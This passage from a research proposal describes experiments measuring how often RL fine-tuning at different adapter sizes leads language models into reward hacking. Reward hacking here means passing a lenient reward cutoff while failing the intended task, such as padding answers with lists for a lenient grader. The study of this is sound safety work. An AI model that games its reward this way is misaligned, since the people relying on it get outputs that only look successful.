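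The last stage repeats the training with all the weights. It needs a separate estimate of the exploit share, made by adding noise to the full model, because TinyLoRA samples cover only a tiny part of weight space. Detecting a difference between exploit rates of 15% in subspace runs and 30% in full runs would take about 121 successful runs of each kind. If the exploit rate matches the sampled share for subspace training but not for full fine-tuning, the small adapter is a poor model of full fine-tuning.

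### The intrinsic dimension of an exploit

A second test raises the number of trainable directions and records the number at which training starts to find the exploit. It uses the procedure for measuring intrinsic dimension, except that a run counts as a success only if it passes the reward cutoff and fails the intended one.

The experiment can use the range of sizes from the sweep by Morris and colleagues, who used TinyLoRA for up to about 1,000 trained numbers, LoRA-XS from there to about a million, and ordinary LoRA beyond that. Within TinyLoRA, the experimenter should keep the old random directions when adding new ones, so that every exploit available at 13 directions remains available at 50. If exploits then become rarer, the cause is a change in what training finds.

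An exploit's intrinsic dimension can be defined as the smallest number of directions at which at least half of the runs end in that exploit. This is more stable than the number at which the exploit first appears, which is a poor measure because it depends on how many runs are done. If 5% of runs end in an exploit, there is a 64% chance of seeing at least one in 20 runs and a 99% chance in 100. Twenty runs at each number of directions, spread over several draws of the random matrices, would give a rough estimate.

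Scores don't always improve as the number of trained parameters grows, so the result shouldn't depend on a single parameter count. On six maths tests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and 49.6% with 49. The 3-billion-parameter model's average fell from 46.1% with 504 to 45.2% with 8,064. Exploit frequencies from 20 runs will probably vary more, since their standard error is about 11 percentage points when the true frequency is 50%.

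For comparison, the experimenter also measures how many dimensions the intended solution needs by closing the loophole, training at the same sizes, and finding the size at which half of the runs pass the intended criterion. If the exploit needs fewer dimensions than the intended solution, training at sizes between the two thresholds will tend to produce exploits, as in the earlier example with 20 and 200 dimensions. If the exploit needs more, a small adapter may prevent it while still allowing the model to learn the task. Above both thresholds, the number of dimensions doesn't determine which solution training tends to find, so the experimenter should use the frequency from the many-seed test instead.

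The exploit may also appear in fewer than half of the training runs at every adapter size, even if the subspace contains it. Training might consistently lead to honest solutions, or the anchor might produce the exploit too rarely for GRPO to reinforce it. Fitting an adapter to a teacher that already has the exploit can distinguish these cases from one where the adapter is too small.

The same runs would show how reward hacking changes with adapter rank, with full fine-tuning as the largest size. Morris and colleagues found that models with larger adapters tended to earn more reward and write longer answers. Their exact-match reward left little to exploit, but longer answers would leave more room for lists under a lenient grader.

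A fair comparison between adapter sizes needs a separate learning-rate search for each size, because size changes the effective learning rate. It should also compare runs at equal reward. Suppose 10% of rank-1 runs and 40% of rank-64 runs end in exploits, but the rank-64 runs also earn far more reward. Checking every run for exploits when it first reaches 85% reward would show whether rank itself matters or whether larger adapters just more often reach the rewards where exploits are common.
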